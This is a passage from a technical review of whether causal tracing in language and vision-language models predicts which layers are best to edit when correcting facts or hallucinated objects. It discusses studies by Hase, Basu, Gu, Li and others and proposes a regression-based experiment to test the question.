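| Sandhu and colleagues | False objects in captions | 32 attention heads | 19 of 32 layers in LLaVA-1.5-7B |

Only the studies by Cheng and colleagues and by Sandhu and colleagues used the same model. Their sites can't be compared head by head because Causal Route Gating has no fixed list of heads. V-SEAM offers a comparison in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The heads it found harmful for all seven types of question are in layers 29 to 31, whereas Cheng and colleagues found that acting only on very late layers worked less well.

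The one possible match for the copying heads that Rudman and colleagues found is the first attention block of InternVL3-8B, which is among that model's three strongest hallucination components. InternVL3-8B uses Qwen2.5, the successor to the language model in which they found the heads. But the match is between a whole block and only a few heads, and it doesn't extend to Qwen3-VL, where the strongest components are near the end of the network.

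The methods make some disagreement likely. Liu and colleagues corrupted the image and left the question unchanged. A head that only copies words from the question would have nearly the same output in the clean and corrupted runs, so restoring its clean output would change little. Their trace can therefore miss the kind of head that Rudman and colleagues found by removing heads from runs with intact images.

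Rudman and colleagues also tested whether the attention heads they identified matter for ordinary questions about objects. Removing them left LLaVA-OneVision's POPE accuracy at 89.3% and raised it by one point in each of the other two models. The heads that make a model repeat a false number therefore seem to have little to do with whether it says an absent object is present, although accuracy could stay similar if false and missed objects changed in opposite directions.

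## Whether causal tracing predicts where edits work

The case for using a causal trace to choose where to edit has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A trace finds the layers that carry the information behind an answer.
2. An edit works best in the layers that carry this information.
3. A trace therefore shows where to edit.

The conclusion could be true in a weak or a strong sense. In the weak sense, the average trace over many questions picks out a range of layers where edits tend to work. In the strong sense, the trace of a single question shows which layer to edit to correct that answer. Suppose a model falsely reports a mouse in one picture and a keyboard in another, and someone traces and edits both answers at two layers:

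| Invented example | Tracing score | Effect of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse, layer 5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Keyboard, layer 5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Keyboard, layer 15 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Mouse, layer 15 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

Across the four rows, tracing scores have a correlation of 0.89 with how well the edits work, because layer 15 has both higher tracing scores and better edits. Within each layer, edits work equally well whatever the tracing score. The layer alone is enough to predict all four results, so a test of the strong claim has to measure how much tracing scores improve predictions once the layer is known.

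### Whether a trace singles out one layer

Causal tracing identifies the range of layers carrying the information more reliably than it identifies a single layer. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced facts in GPT-2 XL, a text-only model with 48 layers, and reworded the prompts. The trace peaked at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 for a third wording. For a fact about the Space Needle, rewording the prompt moved the peak from layer 18 to layer 14.

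These are a few examples chosen to demonstrate a software tool, so they don't show how often this happens. But if wording alone can move the peak by eight layers, one trace is weak evidence that a fact is in layer 16. Traces of recognised objects in VLMs are also more consistent in the broad stages they identify than in the exact layers.

### A test on 652 facts

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits work best where the trace is strongest. They used GPT-J, a text-only model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and 652 facts that it could complete correctly. For each fact, they added noise to the words naming the subject and restored the MLP outputs in windows of five layers. They then edited the same fact at different layers, one at a time.

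Their main editing method was ROME, which rewrites the output matrix of one MLP block so that the model gives a new answer about a subject. For example, an edit could make the model complete "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in" with "Sweden". They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

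ROME edits GPT-J at layer 6, a choice based on average causal traces. At that layer, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and how well the edit worked was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. If tracing predicted where edits work, edits at layer 6 would work best for facts with a large tracing effect there.

Hase and colleagues also calculated the share of variation in rewrite scores ($R^2$) that each factor could explain. The choice of layer alone explained 0.947 and the tracing effect alone explained 0.016. Together they explained 0.948, so the tracing effect added about a tenth of a percentage point to the layer's share.

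The figure of 0.947 must largely reflect the failure of edits at the last layer, since ROME's average score was above 96% at every other layer tested. Those high scores also left little difference between facts for a trace to explain. Fine-tuning methods left more variation to explain, but tracing did hardly any better there. When Hase and colleagues fine-tuned one layer to strengthen known facts, the choice of layer explained only 0.383 of the variation, and adding the trace raised this to 0.393.

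That experiment used one of four variants of the editing task. Hase and colleagues designed these variants in case replacing a fact was the wrong test. The table gives the range over four editing methods: ROME, MEMIT (which spreads an edit like ROME's over several layers), fine-tuning one layer, and fine-tuning five layers.

| Task | Aim of the edit | $R^2$ from the layer | Added by the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
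| Original task | Make a false answer likely | 0.677–0.947 | 0.001–0.002 |
| Tracing reversal | Bring back the answer that the model gave under noise | 0.067–0.751 | 0–0.015 |
| Fact erasure | Make the true answer unlikely | 0.643–0.925 | 0–0.003 |
| Fact amplification | Make the true answer more likely | 0.383–0.905 | 0–0.011 |
| Fact forcing | Make the true answer likely despite noise on the subject | 0.345–0.697 | 0.003–0.032 |

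Erasure and amplification are the closest to removing a false object and strengthening a real one, and tracing was almost useless for predicting whether either would succeed. It was related to success mainly when Hase and colleagues used fine-tuning for fact forcing, and even there it explained only about 3 percentage points more of the variance. They attribute this link to the noisy input that fact forcing shares with tracing. Edits against hallucination normally act on intact images, so they lack the one feature that seemed to connect tracing to editing success.

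The result also held for a second dataset, for GPT-2 XL, and for a localisation method that sets activations to zero instead of restoring them. It held for the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers, which rules out the explanation that most facts are spread across too many layers for location to matter. However, Hase and colleagues tuned their editing methods only at layer 6 in GPT-J. Edits at other layers might have worked better with their own settings, which could have changed how edit success varied with the trace.

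Hase and colleagues don't dismiss tracing, which helped show that MLP blocks in the early and middle layers matter at the last word of the subject. ROME does work better at that word than at others. In their view, tracing shows where the model carries information, which need not be where an edit can best change the output.

### Why an edit can succeed elsewhere

ROME succeeds even at layers where causal tracing shows little effect. Hase and colleagues hypothesize that this is because an edit at one layer may override what several others contribute to the hidden state.

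In an example from Benz and colleagues, an edit seems to have bypassed the usual process of recall. GPT-2 XL completes "Elon Musk was born in" with "South Africa", and the logit lens first shows a related word among its ten most likely at layer 39. After they edited layer 17 to produce "Germany", that word was already the most likely at layer 24, 15 layers earlier. Causal tracing had pointed to layer 7 for this prompt, but editing there gave similar results.

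If an edit can override information from elsewhere, its success is also poor evidence that the edited site held the information. Wang and Veitch (2025) showed this in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, using attention heads in Alpaca-7B, a text-only model. They used probes to find the 16 heads, out of 1,024, most associated with truthful answers. Shifting these heads along the direction that separates true from false answers made the model more truthful, while shifting 16 random heads in the same way often had no noticeable effect. This looks like strong evidence that the chosen heads held the information.

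Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. The trained edit at the chosen heads worked about as well as fine-tuning the attention outputs of all layers, but trained edits at random heads were often just as good. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time. For five of them, editing that head alone was as effective, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

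They located the heads with probes rather than causal tracing, so their result doesn't test a trace directly. It does show that a comparison with random sites depends on the kind of edit. For example, Liu and colleagues scaled random components of VLMs by a fixed factor as a control, and a trained edit might have made those components effective too. But Sandhu and colleagues retrained random heads in LLaVA-1.5 and saw no improvement in captions, so the choice of site can matter even for a trained edit. It probably matters more for a crude edit like scaling, which can only amplify or weaken what a component already does.

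The weak claim, about average traces and ranges of layers, has more support. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied text models that fill in masked words over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. They traced facts and then edited 500 facts at different layers. The early and middle MLP blocks at the subject's last word stood out in both the traces and the edits.

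The layers where edits worked best overlapped with, but did not exactly match, those that stood out in the traces, so Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by measuring edit success directly.

### Editing weights in vision-language models

Basu and colleagues tested the idea in a VLM in 2024 with a method called MultEdit. Their trace of factual questions about pictures had favoured the first few MLP blocks of LLaVA, and MultEdit changes the output matrix of one such block. Suppose LLaVA gives the wrong city for the question "Which city is this building located in?" MultEdit takes the vector $k$ that enters the matrix at the word "building". It then searches for an output $z$ that would make the right city likely, and changes the matrix $W$ so that $k$ produces something close to $z$:

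$$W_{\text{new}} = (\lambda W + z k^{\top})(\lambda I + k k^{\top})^{-1}$$

Multiplying this by $k$ shows what the edit does:

$$W_{\text{new}}\,k = \frac{\lambda\,Wk + \lVert k \rVert^2 z}{\lambda + \lVert k \rVert^2}$$

Basu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.01. If $k$ has length 1, the new output for $k$ is 99% $z$ and 1% the old output. The output doesn't change for any input at right angles to $k$. This calculation doesn't require the block to have stored the old answer. The edit only needs a vector that identifies the question and later layers that respond to $z$.

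On about 450 questions that LLaVA had answered wrongly, MultEdit raised the average probability of the right answer from 0.07 to 0.82, and the probability was 0.76 when the question was rephrased. Accuracy on unrelated questions fell by 1.5%. MultEdit also added facts about rare landmarks to the model, and the probability of the right answer was 0.83 after those edits.

Edits to early layers worked better than edits to middle or late ones, which supports the weak claim. Among the early layers, layer 2 gave the best results. But edits to middle and late layers also had a substantial effect, and Basu and colleagues noted that this resembled what Hase and colleagues had found. An early edit also leaves more layers to process the new information, an advantage that doesn't depend on where the model stores the fact.

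Later comparisons of multimodal editing methods don't establish how well MultEdit performs. Neither *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Gu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) nor *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) includes it as a baseline. *MMKE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for edits to visual knowledge, found that existing methods perform well on rephrased questions but poorly on new questions that depend on the edited fact. Most also changed answers about unrelated images more than answers to unrelated text. MultEdit's tests covered rephrased and unrelated questions, but not questions that depend on the edited fact.

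Gu and colleagues compared three ways of choosing which layers to edit, using the same trained network to calculate the weight changes. The first always used the last three layers, and the second used the layers with the highest causal-tracing scores. The third, called Fast Localization, applied the logit lens before and after each MLP block in the second half of the model and picked the blocks that most raised the probability of the desired answer.

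| Layers edited | Edited question answered correctly | Related questions about the same picture | Unrelated questions about the same picture left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last three | 94.77% | 70.90% | 19.83% |
| Highest tracing scores | 95.22% | 75.01% | 17.43% |
| Fast Localization | 96.00% | 76.25% | 19.66% |

Edits to the traced layers carried over to related questions better, by about four points, but were slightly worse at leaving unrelated answers unchanged. Fast Localization did at least as well as tracing on all three measures. It needs only one forward pass, whereas Gu and colleagues report that tracing one item took about nine and a half minutes.

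This is evidence that the last three layers are a poor default, but not that tracing is needed to find better ones. Gu and colleagues didn't try middle layers chosen at random or by a simple rule. The paper is also unclear about which model the comparison describes. The caption names Gemma3, but the row for the last three layers is identical to a result the paper gives elsewhere for InternVL3.5.

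Other researchers have chosen layers by testing edits directly. *DualEdit* (2025) changes text representations at layer 16 and visual ones at layer 19 because edits there worked best. Jiang and colleagues chose ProjectAway's layers by trying every pair.

### How much of IRI's gain depends on the trace

IRI depends on tracing more directly than the other edits against hallucination, since it uses recovery rates both to select layers and to weight each source layer. Li and colleagues varied these choices on adversarial POPE with LLaVA-1.5-7B, retuning the injection strengths for each version. The last column below is calculated from their accuracies.

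| Version of IRI | Accuracy | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 78.96% | 0% |
| Full method (3 source layers, 10 target layers) | 85.17% | 100% |
| Only the first ten layers | 78.46% | −8% |
| Only the last ten layers | 80.42% | 24% |
| No recovery-rate weights | 84.42% | 88% |
| One source layer | 82.92% | 64% |
| Five source layers | 84.76% | 93% |
| Five target layers | 83.32% | 70% |
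| Fifteen target layers | 84.49% | 89% |

IRI's gain depends heavily on which layers it is applied to. Restricting it to the first ten layers removed the whole gain, and restricting it to the last ten removed about three quarters. This fits the trace, in which attention outputs at the last token had their strongest effects in the middle layers.

The exact recovery rates matter much less. The full method gained 6.21 points, and the version without weights gained 5.46, or 88% as much. On 3,000 questions, the difference is about 22 answers and could be due to chance. Adding a fourth and fifth source layer, which ranked lower in the trace, reduced the gain by only 0.41 points. These results support the choice of a broad region far more than a precise ranking within it, although Li and colleagues conclude that the weights make the injection more precise.

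Causal tracing may not be needed even to find the right region. LLaVA-1.5 has 32 layers, so excluding the first ten and last ten leaves 12, from which three source layers can be chosen in 220 ways. Li and colleagues don't report results for three layers chosen at random from these 12. If most random choices gained five or six points, the recovery rates would have contributed little beyond "use the middle layers", which attention knockout also suggests.

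Editing the first ten layers gave worse results than no edit, but tuning could have improved the results by setting the edit's strength close to zero. Either Li and colleagues didn't try such small values, or scores vary by half a point from run to run.

Tracing has been less reliable for choosing which components to suppress. Suppressing the components Liu and colleagues chose worked better than suppressing random ones, but in one model, halving the components that were supposed to ground the answer in the picture also reduced false "Yes" answers.

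### An experiment that could decide

These VLM studies report average results for each choice of layers, so they can't test the strong claim. Testing it requires tracing and editing the same false answer at every layer, as Hase and colleagues did for facts.

The experiment should use checked labels and start with questions about absent objects that a VLM wrongly answers "Yes". It should pair each question with a correctly answered one about an object that is present in the same picture. Comparing the two answers after an edit shows whether the edit corrects the error or just makes "No" more likely.

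To trace the false "Yes", the clean run must be the one in which the model makes the mistake, and the corruption should stop the model from answering "Yes". Covering the shadow that looks like a mouse might do this. If the error comes from the question's wording, the researcher could replace "mouse" with another absent object whose presence the model correctly denies. Each block's tracing score is then its recovery rate for "Yes", measured in logits and excluding questions where the corruption has little effect.

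The researcher then edits every layer in turn, and should try the same number of settings at each one, using separate tuning pictures, because settings tuned at one layer may not suit another. *Uncovering Entity Identity Confusion in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026), which moves edits between language-model layers and the vision side, lists separate training settings for each location. Running both a simple edit, such as scaling a block's output, and a trained edit would also help, because Wang and Veitch found that the two can lead to opposite conclusions about a site.

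For false answer $i$ and layer $l$, let $E_{i,l}$ be the amount by which the edit lowers the lead of "Yes" over "No", minus the amount by which it lowers that lead for the partner question. A constant shift towards "No" then scores zero. The test is a regression:

$$E_{i,l} = a_l + b_i + c\,T_{i,l} + e_{i,l}$$

Here $a_l$ is the average effect of editing layer $l$, $b_i$ allows for some answers being easier to correct than others, $T_{i,l}$ is the tracing score, and $e_{i,l}$ is the unexplained remainder. The strong claim predicts that $c$ is clearly positive and that including $T$ improves predictions for new pictures. The weak claim predicts only that layers with high average tracing scores also have high $a_l$. In the mouse and keyboard example, the weak claim is true and $c$ is zero.

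A value of $c$ near zero could also mean that the traces are too noisy. To check, the researcher should trace each question twice, with different noise or wording, and correlate the two sets of scores after subtracting each layer's average. If that correlation is 0.25, even a perfect underlying relationship with edit success could produce an observed correlation of at most $\sqrt{0.25} = 0.5$. The researcher could also apply the same edits to the corrupted pictures. Hase and colleagues found their only link between tracing and edit success with corrupted inputs, so if no link appears there either, the experiment may not be sensitive enough.

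The next step should be to compare four ways of choosing the layer for each edit, using new pictures: from the question's own trace, from the average trace, from the edits that worked best on the tuning pictures, and at random from the middle layers. The best method corrects the most false answers for a given number of real objects lost. If the tuning edits work as well as a trace, tracing isn't needed to choose the layer.

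The simple version is practical to run. It takes 160,000 forward passes, less than half the number Li and colleagues used to trace one model. With 500 false answers and 64 attention and MLP blocks, one set of traces takes 32,000 passes, and editing both questions in each pair takes another 64,000. Trying five strengths per block on 100 tuning pairs takes the remaining 64,000. Finding enough errors may be harder. If a model wrongly answers "Yes" to one in ten questions about absent objects, collecting 500 errors requires about 5,000 such questions, more than three times as many as POPE's adversarial split contains.
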